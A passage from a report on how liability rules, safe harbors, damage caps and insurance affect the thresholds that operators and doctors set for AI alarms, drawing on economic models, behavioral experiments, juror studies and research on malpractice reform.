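The economists Schwartzstein and Shleifer make a more general case. In their model, new activities benefit society more than they benefit the firms that undertake them, and both courts and regulators make mistakes about which firms should take precautions. If nobody made mistakes, negligence liability alone would work as well as any combination of liability and regulation. Because courts make mistakes, the risk of lawsuits discourages useful activities, and a regulator that screens firms in advance can raise welfare by reducing that risk. Under the model, complying with regulation should sometimes exempt a firm from liability and sometimes only reduce the penalty.

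Reducing damages for compliance can lead to a better threshold than abolishing them. If following the 3% plan cut the utility's damages by 90%, the utility would bear a tenth of fire losses and a tenth of shutoff costs. It would then choose a 1% threshold, even though the regulator had approved 3%.

### Combining regulation with liability

A safe harbor replaces liability with regulation for operators that comply. Lawmakers can also require a minimum level of care and leave liability in place above it. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, names four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether injurers can pay in full, whether victims will sue, and what each system costs to run. For power lines these considerations conflict. The utility probably knows its lines better than a regulator does, which favors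 liability. But a large fire can cost more than the utility owns, and households seldom sue over an outage, which favors regulation.

In *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), Shavell finds that using both liability and regulation is generally better than using either alone. The regulator in the model cannot tell how much harm each firm might cause, so it has to set one standard for all. Liability varies with the harm, but it is too weak because some firms are never sued or cannot pay.

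Suppose an operator bears all its shutoff costs but pays for only half of its misses. A fire would cost $200 million on one of its lines and $1 billion on another, so the best thresholds are 1% and 0.2%. Liability alone leads the operator to choose 2% and 0.4%. If a regulator that cannot tell the lines apart forbids any threshold above 1%, the operator lowers the threshold on the ordinary line to 1% but keeps the dangerous line at 0.4%, because it can still be sued over fires there. If the regulator instead made 1% a full safe harbor, the operator would raise the dangerous line's threshold to 1%, five times the best level.

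Shavell's argument depends on some injurers not paying. Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, a working paper that became a 1990 article, assume that every victim sues and every injurer can pay, but that nobody knows in advance where the court will set the standard of care. A firm chooses a level of precaution x to minimize

c(x) + A(x)R(x),

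where c is the cost of precaution, A is the expected harm and R is the probability that the court will find x inadequate. As in Calfee and Craswell's analysis, the firm may take too much or too little care. Kolstad and colleagues then add a regulation that requires precaution of at least s. The firm now knows that no court will accept less than s, so it rules out the lenient standards and considers the strict ones more likely. R(x) becomes R(x)/R(s), which is larger, and the firm takes more care even if it already exceeded the minimum. Regulation therefore helps if the firm was taking too little care and does harm if it was taking too much.

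Where regulation helps, Kolstad and colleagues find that the required minimum should be lower than the best level of care, x*. The right minimum satisfies

c′(x*)[R(s) − R(x*)] = A(x*)r(x*),

where r is the rate at which more precaution reduces the probability of losing in court. The right side is positive, so R(s) has to be larger than R(x*), which means that s is below x*. For an alarm, more precaution means a lower threshold. A regulator that wants operators to choose 1% should therefore forbid only thresholds somewhat above 1% and rely on the fear of lawsuits for the rest. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in a comment on the article, completed the argument by adding a mild premise.

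This result holds only if a negligent firm must pay for all the harm it causes, including harm that proper care would not have prevented. If a court uses logged forecasts to judge each night separately, the reason for a lenient rule disappears. Under the same uncertain standard, the operator that bears all shutoff costs chooses a threshold of about 1.28%, and it lowers this to exactly 1% if a regulator forbids anything higher. The ban also lowers the threshold of the operator that bears a tenth of those costs, from about 0.65% to 0.59%, which is further from the best level. A ban on high thresholds therefore suits an operator that shuts down too seldom, but this one needs a safe harbor.

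### Damage caps and insurance

An operator cannot pay more in damages than it has. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) gives the example of a person with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of harm and faces the same penalty as for causing $30,000 of harm. Similarly, an electric utility with $100 million in assets may spend too little on the safety of a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses. A legal cap on damages has much the same effect, except that it applies separately to each accident. A company can lose its assets only once, so an operator already close to bankruptcy has even less reason to prevent another accident.

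A damage cap lowers b, the operator's share of the loss, and so raises the private threshold, (a/b)(C/L). A $50 million cap on a $200 million fire reduces b to a quarter. If a shutoff costs $2 million and the operator bears all of it, the threshold is $2 million divided by $50 million, or 4%. The threshold drops to 0.4% if the operator bears only a tenth of the shutoff cost.

| Cap per fire | $200 million fire, operator bears all shutoff costs | $200 million fire, operator bears a tenth | $1 billion fire, operator bears all shutoff costs | $1 billion fire, operator bears a tenth |
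|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| $50 million | 4% | 0.4% | 4% | 0.4% |
| $20 million | 10% | 1% | 10% | 1% |
| Best threshold | 1% | 1% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The cap makes the first operator's threshold worse and the second operator's better. With a $20 million cap, the second operator's underpayment for fires exactly cancels its underpayment for outages. But a better threshold does not always reduce needless shutoffs. In the example of 100,000 line-nights, no forecast lies between 0.1% and 0.5%, so the $50 million cap prevents no needless shutoffs. The cap would have to be below $40 million to prevent any.

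With a $20 million cap, the second operator pays a tenth of every cost, so it also gains a tenth of what society gains from the better forecasting model. That is about $512 million, compared with $112 million under a known negligence standard. But a cap that corrects the threshold for ordinary fires will leave it too high for catastrophes, because the operator treats the $1 billion fire exactly like the $200 million one. It sets both thresholds at 1%, although the more dangerous line should have a threshold of 0.2%.

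Shavell finds that limited assets matter less under negligence than under strict liability, because an injurer that takes due care is not liable. Suppose damages are capped at $50 million per fire, the operator bears all shutoff costs, and a court will hold it liable for every fire if its threshold is above 1%. Complying costs the operator $3.6 billion, all for shutoffs. A 4% threshold would cost $4.1 billion, including $3.5 billion in capped damages for 70 fires, so the operator complies. Under strict liability, it would also pay $2 billion in damages for the 40 fires that still occur at a 1% threshold, so a 4% threshold would be cheaper. Negligence loses this advantage if the court judges each night by its logged forecast. On a night with a 2% forecast, the operator would rather risk $1 million in expected damages than pay $2 million for a shutoff under either rule.

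Shavell also assumes that precautions require effort from the injurer rather than money. MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, finds that when precautions cost money, strict liability leads to more care than negligence. A utility loses money when it shuts off power, so Shavell's ranking may not apply to it.

Insurance can restore the missing incentive, but operators with few assets have little reason to buy it. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 who bought $100,000 of coverage would spend 70% of the premium on losses that victims would otherwise bear. He shows that an injurer whose assets can't cover the harm buys no insurance if it cares only about average costs. An injurer that dislikes risk buys insurance only if its assets exceed a certain level.

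Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that requiring liability insurance tends to improve care if insurers can observe it and to weaken care if they cannot. The requirement may also keep people with few assets out of worthwhile activities.

An AI system makes an operator's care unusually easy to observe, because an insurer can read the logged forecasts. Suppose the insurer covers the whole $200 million loss and charges a fair premium each night based on the forecast. The operator with the $50 million cap then pays the full expected cost of leaving a line on. If it bears all shutoff costs, its threshold falls from 4% to the best level of 1%. If it bears a tenth of them, its threshold falls from 0.4% to 0.1%, which is even further below the best level. With a flat annual premium, neither operator would pay extra for a fire, so neither would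 have a financial reason to shut off a line. A deductible, the part of each loss that the insured company pays itself, would restore some of that reason. A $20 million deductible affects the threshold the same way as a $20 million cap, but the victims receive full compensation.

### Dividing liability between maker and user

In the models so far, one company chooses the threshold and pays for the consequences. But when a hospital buys a diagnostic algorithm, the maker decides how accurate it is and a doctor decides whether to trust it. *Advisory algorithms and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2022) models this arrangement. A monopoly maker chooses the quality and price of an algorithm that predicts whether a risky decision, such as an aggressive treatment, would harm a third party. The user decides whether to buy it. If the prediction is favorable, the user can also make an effort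 to judge whether the treatment is worthwhile in this case. A wrong favorable prediction corresponds to a miss.

Making the user strictly liable works well if the user knows how accurate the algorithm is. A more accurate algorithm reduces the damages the user owes, so the user will pay more for it, and the maker earns back what it spends on accuracy.

This mechanism fails if the user is overconfident about the algorithm. Suppose an error costs $1,000 and the maker could raise accuracy from 80% to 90% for $50 per use. The improvement is worth $100 per use. But a user who believes accuracy would rise from 95% to 97% will pay only $20 more, so the maker does not invest. If the maker were liable for the errors, it would save the $100 itself and make the improvement.

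Making the maker fully liable creates another problem, because the user stops exercising judgment. In the 2022 model, the user makes the effort only if its cost, k, is no more than

(1 − φ)(1 − v)(αh − vw).

Here φ is the accuracy the user perceives, v is the chance that the risky decision brings the user a benefit w, h is the harm from an error, and α is the user's share of liability. If α is zero, the expression is negative and the user never makes the effort. With a harm of $1,000, a 50% chance of a $200 benefit and an effort that costs $20, a user who believes the algorithm is 90% accurate will make the effort only if she bears at least half the harm. A user who believes the algorithm is 97% accurate won't make the effort even if she bears all the harm.

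Obidzinski and Oytana recommend giving the maker as large a share of liability as possible while leaving the user enough that they keep exercising judgment. They also find that a negligence rule holding the maker to a minimum quality generally gives the best result.

Obidzinski and Oytana's 2022 result assumes that overconfident users underestimate how much an improvement in quality will help. *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2025) drops that assumption and reaches more cautious conclusions. If users believe that the same improvement would raise accuracy from 82% to 97%, they will pay $150 more for a gain worth $100, and the maker will invest too much. A minimum quality standard cannot correct this overinvestment. The 2025 paper adds that courts may not know the right standard or how much the maker invested, and that the maker may misjudge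 what courts will demand. Giving the maker a larger share of liability can still help, but it does not always bring accuracy closer to the best level.

Maker liability can also slow the spread of a useful system. *Artificial intelligence, inattention and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2024) gives an example in which a maker chooses between a system that needs human intervention 60% of the time and a more expensive one that needs it 20% of the time. People are less attentive when they are needed less often, so more harm results each time the second system needs them. The second system is still better for society, with a social cost of 39, compared with 41 for the first and 50 for no system. If users bear the harm, the maker earns 11 from the first system and 7 from the second, so it builds the first. If the maker bears the harm, it loses 1 on the first and earns 1 on the second.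 But it can earn 2 by raising the price of the second system and selling only to the 75% of users who understand their own inattention, which leaves the other 25% without a system.

*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) finds a similar conflict without assuming that anyone is overconfident. An expert, such as a surgeon, chooses between a safe option and a risky one that may harm a third party. An AI developer secretly chooses how much to invest in accuracy. The expert can pay to check the AI's recommendation, which catches some hallucinations (plausible but false outputs).

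If the expert is liable, she checks whenever checking is worthwhile and chooses the risky option only when she should. But the developer invests nothing in improvements, because buyers cannot see them and won't pay for them. If the developer is liable, it invests, but the expert will often check too little and take too many risks. An expert who worries a lot about her reputation may instead check too much, or avoid a risk that was worth taking.

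Whether it is better to hold the expert or the developer liable depends on how reliable the AI already is. Applied to an illustration by De Chiara and colleagues, their formulas imply that a liable expert ignores the AI if it is reliable less than about 14% of the time, checks it between 14% and 89%, and trusts it above that. If the developer is liable, the expert never checks. If the AI is reliable half the time without further investment, a liable developer would raise that to about 63%, but society still does better with a liable expert who checks. Developer liability is better once reliability without further investment exceeds about 65%. These percentages come from invented costs, but they show how a rule that suits an early alarm could become the wrong one as the technology improves. Better checking can also backfire, since a developer gains less from preventing errors that the expert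 would catch anyway.

The conflict arises because buyers can't observe accuracy. If they could, expert liability would lead both sides to make the right choices. Published test results for alarms would therefore strengthen the case for holding hospitals and utilities liable. De Chiara and colleagues also consider making the developer pay only if the expert checked. This rule often leads to too much checking and requires the expert to prove that she checked.

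### Default thresholds

Neither Obidzinski and Oytana nor De Chiara and colleagues model a user who can change an alarm's threshold. In the first model, the rule that turns a prediction into a decision is fixed. In the second, an expert can reject the AI's recommendation but is then liable for any harm, even where the developer would otherwise pay. If courts treated changing the threshold like rejecting a recommendation, the maker's default setting would become a safe harbor for the user.

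Suppose a software company ships a shutoff system with a default threshold of 3% and pays for misses as long as the utility keeps that setting. The utility has no reason to lower the threshold, because it would pay for more shutoffs while only the software company saved on damages. If the default is 0.2%, the utility has little reason to raise it, because it would then pay for misses itself. It would leave a line on at a forecast of 0.5% only if it bore more than half the cost of a shutoff. The default therefore tends to persist whether it is too high or too low, and a user who overestimates the software's accuracy may never question the default.

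The maker would want a very low default. If each shutoff costs it $40,000 in lost sales and each miss costs it $200 million, its private threshold is 0.02%, and the system would recommend a shutoff almost every night. The utility would have to raise the threshold to keep the power on, and would then take over the liability. The maker could use an unworkable default to avoid paying for misses, as long as customers had no better product to buy.

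Courts could use the logs to divide the misses more precisely. If the default is 0.5%, the utility has raised it to 1% and a fire starts on a night with a 0.7% forecast, the default would have prevented the fire and the utility should pay. If the forecast was 0.3%, neither setting would have prevented the fire, so the utility's change made no difference. Under this rule, the maker still has a reason to set a low default if it is strictly liable for every remaining miss. If the maker pays only when the default itself is defective, and courts count false alarms when deciding whether it is, the maker can ship a 1% default without fear of liability and has a reason not to go lower, because it would lose sales.

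## Experiments on setting thresholds and judging errors

The economic models assume that people lower their threshold by the right amount when misses become more expensive, and that courts compare a precaution's burden with the risk. Psychologists and economists have tested parts of both assumptions, mostly on students or online volunteers playing for small sums.

### How far people move a threshold

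The cost-loss rule is easiest to test when people know the probability of harm. Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee (2026), in *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, gave 207 people at the University of Arkansas $25 each and told them the chance, from 5% to 30%, that a randomly drawn ball would be black. A black ball cost an unprotected participant $20, and protection cost $5, so the best threshold for buying it was a risk of 5/20, or 25%. At a 10% risk, 13% of participants bought protection. At 30%, 70% did. Most participants therefore followed the rule at both levels. But 29% started buying protection at a risk of 15% or less, and about 30% switched back and forth as the risk rose, which is inconsistent with any fixed threshold.

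Operators often have to set a cutoff on a score instead, and people find this harder. In *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions*, Botzer, Meyer and colleagues had 72 industrial engineering students run a simulated quality-control line. A red light marked a product as probably faulty, and the students chose how high a density reading had to be to trigger it. They could change the setting after every ten products. In some batches, students lost 120 points for a miss and 50 for rejecting a sound product. Other batches reversed these penalties. A correct rejection carried no penalty, so the best threshold was 50/(50 + 120), or 29%, when misses had the larger penalty, and 71% when false alarms did.

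The students' average thresholds, converted into probabilities, were about 50% and 61%. The thresholds moved in the right direction, but only about a quarter as far in log odds as the payoffs required, and practice did not narrow the gap.

The students responded better to changes in the fault rate. When it fell from 85% to 15%, they raised the cutoff a little over half as far as they should have. One group could see, for each setting, the chance that a product with a red light was faulty. This group adjusted almost perfectly to the fault rate and lost 8.7 points per product, compared with 11.8 for students without any such information. But even this group largely ignored the payoffs. Its settings best fitted a rule that maximizes the number of correct decisions, which treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad.

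Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude*, found a similar difference between payoffs and frequencies. They showed 319 online participants two squares of dots for 0.3 seconds and asked which had more. In some trials, a correct answer earned three points on one side and one point on the other. In others, they told participants that one side was three times as likely to be right. Both cues call for the same lean toward the favored side. Participants leaned roughly 70% to 80% as far as they should have in the likelihood trials, but only 30% to 40% as far in the reward trials, where they behaved as if the favored answer were worth about one and a half points instead of three.

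One explanation is that people lose very little by departing slightly from the best threshold, so they have little reason to correct it. Bohil and Maddox found that participants came closer to the best threshold when they lost more by straying from it. In an earlier study that Botzer and colleagues describe, participants adjusted an alarm in the wrong direction about 30% of the time and still performed almost as well as people whose system set the best threshold automatically. Experience may not help much. In *Feedback effects on cost–benefit learning in perceptual categorization*, Maddox and Bohil found that participants' performance stayed about level with ordinary feedback but improved when the feedback came from the best possible strategy. A utility has even less feedback to learn from because fires are so rare.

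If operators behave like these participants, a change in liability will move thresholds less than the formulas predict. If a new law made the earlier operator pay for all of its misses instead of a quarter, the operator should lower its threshold from 4% to 1%. If it moved only a quarter of the way on a logarithmic scale, like Botzer's students, it would stop at about 2.8%. The experiments probably apply better to a nurse or an engineer who adjusts a setting by hand than to a large utility, which could do the calculation properly with analysts and a written cost model.

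### How false alarms change responses

People tend to respond less to unreliable alarms, even when an alarm that is usually wrong is still worth obeying. In 1995 experiments by Getty and colleagues, cited by Botzer and colleagues, participants responded more slowly and less often when a smaller share of alarms was correct. The students Botzer and colleagues tested followed the light in 90% to 95% of cases. However, they obeyed red lights less when faults were rare, even though they would have earned the most by obeying every one. These findings support the assumption in "crying wolf" models such as Takáts's that false alarms make later alarms less effective.

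The effect did not appear in the Arkansas experiment. There, 81% of participants bought protection after a warning from a source that sometimes gave false alarms but never missed a black ball, compared with 83% after a warning from a source that was always right. The chance of a black ball after the less reliable warning averaged 51%, about twice the best threshold, so buying protection was usually sensible. But participants did not learn how their earlier decisions had turned out, and people may need to experience false alarms before they start ignoring warnings.

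False alarms had a larger effect on how participants responded when there was no warning. If the same source reported a white ball, the ball was certainly white, because this source never missed a black one. Even so, 28% of participants paid for protection, compared with 5% when the source was always right. Wiczorek and Meyer observed something similar in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*. In high-risk conditions, an alarm prone to false alarms made people re-check more often both when it sounded and when it didn't. A low threshold can therefore lead to needless precautions even when no alarm sounds, and a count of false alarms would not include them.

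Systems that miss too much also impair performance. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, setting an alert to give four false alarms for every miss improved both accuracy and performance on a second task that participants did at the same time.

Buyers may also care less about false alarms than the earlier argument about sales implied. Ugarov and colleagues told participants a warning's false-alarm and miss rates, then let them bid up to $5 for it. When the risk was 10% or 20%, risk-neutral participants with accurate beliefs reacted too little to false alarms. Their bids fell 58 cents less than the model predicted for each extra dollar of expected false-alarm cost, but only about 2 cents less for each extra dollar of expected miss cost. At higher risks, participants reacted too little to misses. Customers who use published error rates to choose an alarm for a rare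 danger may therefore do little to discourage false alarms until they have used the device for a while.

### Liability rules in the laboratory

None of the experiments above used a liability rule, but one published in 2014 by Vera Angelova, Olivier Armantier and colleagues did. Participants acted as firms that could pay for safety to reduce the chance of harming a third party. They spent similar amounts on safety under strict liability and negligence, and more under either rule than under no liability. Whether a firm could afford full damages made no difference. Theory predicted this result for their design, so the experiment provides little evidence about cases in which the judgment-proof problem should change care.

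But without liability, participants spent much more on safety than a purely selfish firm would have, so liability added less than the theory predicted. Some operators probably also care about harm they don't have to pay for, which makes their effective b higher than their legal liability alone would. Because the participants paid for their own precautions, the experiment does not test the case of a utility whose customers bear most of the cost of a shutoff.

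### Jurors and doctors who disagree with an AI

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) examines how jurors judge decisions after harm has occurred. The study recruited a nationally representative sample of 2,000 American adults in March 2020, of whom about 1,350 remained after attention and comprehension checks. Participants read about a doctor treating ovarian cancer using an AI system that recommended either the standard dose of a drug or one five times as high. The doctor either accepted the recommendation or gave the other dose, and the patient was harmed in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision.

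Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the study in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included physicians because German courts rely heavily on medical experts whom the court appoints. The average ratings were:

| AI's advice | Doctor's response | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
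|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Accepts | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose | Rejects, gives high dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| High dose | Accepts | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| High dose | Rejects, gives standard dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

In all four groups, participants rated a doctor who rejected advice to give the standard dose lower than one who accepted it. When the AI recommended the high dose, the American participants in 2020 slightly preferred the doctor who followed the advice to the one who gave the standard dose. In the later samples, that difference was not statistically significant. Giving ordinary care against an AI's advice thus does not clearly protect a doctor.

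The American penalty for rejecting standard advice fell from 1.9 points to 0.7 between the two studies. Attitudes toward AI may have changed, but the later study also used different wording for its question and had participants imagine themselves as jurors. Both studies used a single story about a drug dose, and neither included the opposing expert testimony that real American jurors would hear.

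The AI in the radiology experiments works more like an alarm, since it either flags a scan or does not. Michael Bernstein and colleagues published the first experiment in NEJM AI in 2025, and Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) gives the main results. More than 1,300 members of the public judged two cases in which a radiologist had missed an abnormality, one in the brain and one in the chest. The researchers varied whether the radiologist used AI, whether the AI had found the abnormality, and whether participants learned how often the AI was wrong.

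In the brain case, the radiologist missed the bleeding in every version of the story. When the story did not mention AI, 56% of participants sided with the patient. That share was 50% when the AI had also missed the bleeding and nearly 75% when the AI had flagged it.

Participants were more lenient towards the radiologist when they were told the AI's error rates. When both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleeding, telling participants what share of the AI's all-clear results were wrong reduced support for the patient from half to a third. Bernstein suggests that people otherwise tend to assume AI is always right, and that learning about its errors makes them more sympathetic to radiologists who contradict it. Most flags from an alarm with a low threshold are false, and a radiologist who had dismissed one could cite that error rate in court.

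Blame also depends on how radiologists work with the AI. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, a follow-up published in Nature Health in March 2026, Bernstein's team gave 282 participants a case in which a radiologist dismissed a correct AI flag. The share who sided with the patient was 74.7% when the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the flag, and 52.9% when the radiologist had read it first without the AI and then again with it. The radiologist who read twice was no more accurate but apparently seemed more careful. It is unknown whether reading twice would also reduce blame when the AI misses something (AJMC, 2026).

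Jurors may also blame the AI, which cannot pay damages. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) asked 199 American participants to divide the fault for harms involving generative AI among the victim, the company deploying the system, its user and the system. A third assigned some fault to the system. When the researchers explained that the system was not a legal person and could not bear fault, much of that blame shifted to the user and the victim. This shift raises the user's b, but it can also reduce the total damages paid because more of the blame falls on the victim.

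### Hindsight

Patients suffered harm in every version of the dosage and radiology cases, so those experiments cannot show how much knowing the outcome affected the verdicts. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested this in 1995 with a case about whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. About a quarter of the participants who judged the case in advance thought the risk justified the expense. More than half of those who saw parallel evidence as jurors after a flood found the city negligent for not taking the precaution. A warning about hindsight made no significant difference.

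Hindsight can therefore push the due threshold below C/L, as the earlier model assumed. The experiment does not show by how much, because the shares of people who favored a precaution do not measure how far each person's threshold moved.

### From blame to thresholds

The radiology results can be put into the formula for the private threshold, which is inversely proportional to b. Assume that a radiologist orders a further test when the expected damages from not testing exceed the cost of the test to her, that every miss leads to a trial, and that the share of participants siding with the patient equals her chance of losing. If a 50% chance of losing leads her to set a threshold of 3%, then:

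- After an AI flag, her chance of losing rises to 75% and her threshold falls to 2%.
- After a flag on a scan that she has already read without the AI, her chance of losing is 53% and her threshold is about 2.8%.
- If the AI is silent and jurors will learn its error rate, her chance of losing is 33% and her threshold rises to 4.5%.

The doctor will act on more flags, and she may also do less when the AI doesn't flag a patient. For example, she orders a test she would otherwise have skipped for a flagged patient with a 2.5% risk, and skips one she would otherwise have ordered for an unflagged patient with a 4% risk. Jurors' reactions therefore give the maker's threshold some influence over her decisions, even when the law leaves them entirely to her. A maker that lowers its threshold produces more flags and makes each one riskier to ignore, at least until jurors learn how many are false. The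 extra testing is an improvement only if she was bearing a smaller share of the cost of misses than of the cost of tests.

These calculations use blame to predict behavior, which none of the juror studies measured. Participants in those studies read a short description and answer alone, while real jurors hear witnesses and deliberate. Most malpractice suits settle before trial, although Tobia and colleagues note that the likely verdict influences the settlement. Doctors also have insurance, may not know how jurors react to AI, and have reasons other than lawsuits to avoid mistakes. The payoff experiments suggest that even people who know the payoffs adjust their thresholds too little.

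In *It's still 100% on me* (2026), physicians discussing the design of a drug-recommendation tool worried about how its advice would look in a malpractice case, and wanted contact details for a trusted person who could check its recommendations. Consulting this person would give them an alternative to obeying or overriding the tool, but it would take time. The body handling negligence claims for England's National Health Service had received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor, according to a September 2026 report cited in *Augmentation or erosion?*

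## What happened when liability law changed in medicine and in duties to warn

American states have changed their malpractice laws many times since the 1970s, and economists have used those changes to study how professionals respond to real lawsuits. Most of these professionals are doctors deciding whether to test or operate, and the others are therapists deciding whether to warn someone about a patient. Nobody appears to have done a comparable study of an AI system's threshold.

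### Comparing places before and after

Suppose average hospital spending per heart patient starts at $10,000 everywhere, then rises to $11,000 in a state that caps malpractice damages and to $11,600 in states that don't change their laws. The estimated effect of the cap is the first increase minus the second, or −$600, about 5% of what spending would otherwise have been. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. If we looked only at the state with the cap, we might conclude that the cap raised spending.

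The method assumes that spending would have risen equally everywhere without the reform. This assumption can fail because legislatures often act when malpractice insurance has become unusually expensive, and because other health policies may change at the same time. Older studies also tend to compare states that reformed later with states that reformed earlier, which can bias the result if the early reforms are still taking effect.

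People made the decisions in these studies. A doctor judges one patient at a time, usually without writing down a probability, and insurance pays most of any damages. An AI operator chooses a threshold once and its software applies it to every case, so a legal change could alter thousands of decisions at once, or none if nobody revisits the setting. The studies are therefore a better guide to the direction of an operator's response than to its size. They also measure procedures and spending rather than thresholds, and the effect of a threshold change on those measures depends on how many cases lie between the old threshold and the new one.

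### Damage caps and heart patients

Kessler and McClellan (1996), in *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?*, examined all elderly Medicare patients treated for serious heart disease in 1984, 1987 and 1990. They matched each patient with the malpractice reforms in their state. Reforms that directly limited liability, such as damage caps, reduced medical spending by 5% to 9%. Deaths and complications did not change substantially.

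Some of the care that stopped must therefore have been defensive medicine, meaning care that protects the doctor from a lawsuit more than it helps the patient. *The Effects of Liability Rules on Medical Practice*, a later account of the research, estimates that the extra treatment cost more than $500,000 for each additional patient who survived a year. The cost per year of life would be lower, since some of those patients lived longer. Reforms that only indirectly limited liability had no substantial effect on spending.

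Medicare and the patient bear most of the cost of another test, so the doctors are in a similar position to the utility that bears a tenth of its shutoff costs. The reforms also affected patients with ischemic heart disease, a narrowing of the heart's arteries, more than those with heart attacks. Heart attacks are more severe, so fewer of those patients are borderline cases that a change in the threshold would affect.

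Later research has weakened the finding on caps. Myungho Paik, Bernard Black and David Hyman studied nine states that adopted caps between 2002 and 2005. They found that Medicare's hospital spending did not change significantly and its spending on doctors' services rose by about 4%. They also re-examined the caps of the 1980s and found that spending did not fall after states adopted them. *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine Revisited* gives two reasons why lower liability could raise spending. Doctors may become more willing to do risky work, and those who earn more by providing risky services have less to fear from doing so.

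### Why births responded differently

A cesarean section (C-section) can protect a baby in distress, but it can also injure the mother, and she may sue over either outcome. *First Do No Harm?* (Currie and MacLeod, 2008) used records of millions of American births from 1989 to 2001 to compare two kinds of reform. Caps on noneconomic damages, which cover pain and suffering, raised the C-section rate by roughly 5% and increased complications of labor. The other kind of reform changed joint and several liability, which lets a patient collect the whole award from any defendant at fault, such as a hospital that was only slightly to blame. After reform, each defendant generally pays only its own share, so a careless doctor can no longer leave the hospital to pay the rest. These reforms reduced both C-sections and complications of labor.

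The two reforms thus pushed the doctor's own liability in opposite directions, and C-sections fell when that liability rose. This is the reverse of defensive medicine. A small extension of the private threshold shows how both patterns can arise. Let L be the loss if the doctor doesn't operate and the baby is harmed, R the expected harm from the operation itself, and b the doctor's share of either. Let G be what she gains by operating, in fees or saved time. She operates when bpL + G > bR, or

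p > R/L − G/(bL).

If the harm to the baby (L) is $1 million and the harm to the mother from operating (R) is $20,000, the expected harms balance when the risk to the baby is 2%. If operating earns the doctor an extra $1,000, her threshold for operating is 1.9% when she bears all the harm and 1% when she bears a tenth of it, so lower liability leads to more operations. If operating costs her $1,000, the thresholds are 2.1% and 3%, and lower liability leads to fewer. The effect of a liability rule on an automatic shutdown that can itself injure people likewise depends on whether shutting down earns or costs money for whoever sets the threshold.

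Currie and MacLeod's results are also weaker for high-risk births, where doctors have less choice, according to a summary in Healthcare Economist's *Tort reform and birth outcomes* (2008). Other researchers have found no effect of caps on C-sections. Michael Frakes, using hospital records from 1979 to 2005, found no evidence that malpractice pressure substantially increased them. Caps did reduce episiotomies, a surgical cut made during vaginal delivery, and shortened hospital stays without a visible change in newborns' health. Safrin's *The C-Section Epidemic* (2018) compared national C-section rates in states with and without damage caps and found that women in states with caps were no less likely to have the operation. Her comparison cannot separate the effect of caps from that of other differences between states, but it does not support the common belief that fear of lawsuits explains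 why a third of American babies are born by C-section.

### Changing the standard of care

Damage caps change how much a doctor loses after a miss, while other reforms changed what courts count as negligent. American courts once compared a doctor with others in the same area, but over several decades many states replaced this local standard with a national one. Doctors in states with few C-sections were then held to a national custom of performing more, and doctors in states with many could cite that custom to defend performing fewer.

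Frakes studied these changes in a 2013 article in the American Economic Review. After a state adopted a national standard, the gap between its use of various treatments and tests and the national average shrank by 30% to 50%, whether the state had started above or below the average. For example, a state that performed 30 C-sections per 100 births when the national average was 20 would fall to between 25 and 27. Frakes found no associated change in patients' health.

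These results support the prediction that operators under a negligence rule follow the due threshold in either direction, although the doctors moved at most halfway. They also fit the warning that people can comply with a standard that isn't a good one. If courts judged AI alarms by industry custom, hospitals and utilities would have a reason to copy each other's settings even where their patients or power lines differed.

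Doctors may respond more to a stricter standard than to a looser one. In a 2016 article, Frakes and Anupam Jena found that treatment quality appeared to improve where the new national standard demanded better care than local custom had. They found no evidence that quality declined where the new standard demanded less.

In a 2014 study, Daniel Waxman and colleagues examined a much larger loosening of liability. Texas, Georgia and South Carolina had changed their laws so that emergency patients could win only by proving gross negligence, which is far worse than ordinary carelessness. The researchers used Medicare records from 1997 to 2011 to compare emergency visits in those states with visits in neighboring ones. Neither CT and MRI scans nor hospital admissions fell in any of the three states. Charges per visit fell by 3.6% in Georgia but did not fall in the other two. The model of a known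 due threshold predicts a clear drop in testing. Emergency doctors may not have trusted the new protection, or may have ordered scans for reasons other than lawsuits. A safe harbor for AI operators might similarly have less effect than the calculations for a purely cost-minimizing utility suggest, particularly if staff keep setting alarms by habit.

### Patients who cannot sue

US military hospitals face almost no liability for treating active-duty service members, which allows a comparison with patients who can sue. Since the Supreme Court decided *Feres v. United States* in 1950, these service members have been unable to sue over negligent treatment there. Their spouses and children can sue over treatment in military hospitals, and everyone can sue over care in civilian ones. In 2019 Congress let service members claim compensation from the Defense Department, but they still cannot take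 these claims to court.

Frakes and Jonathan Gruber used this arrangement in *Defensive Medicine: Evidence from Military Immunity* (2019). Service members who choose a military hospital may differ from those who go elsewhere, so the economists studied closures of military base hospitals, which forced patients into civilian care. They compared the change for active-duty patients, who gained the right to sue, with the change for family members, who already had it. They found what they called suggestive evidence that immunity reduces inpatient spending by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients.

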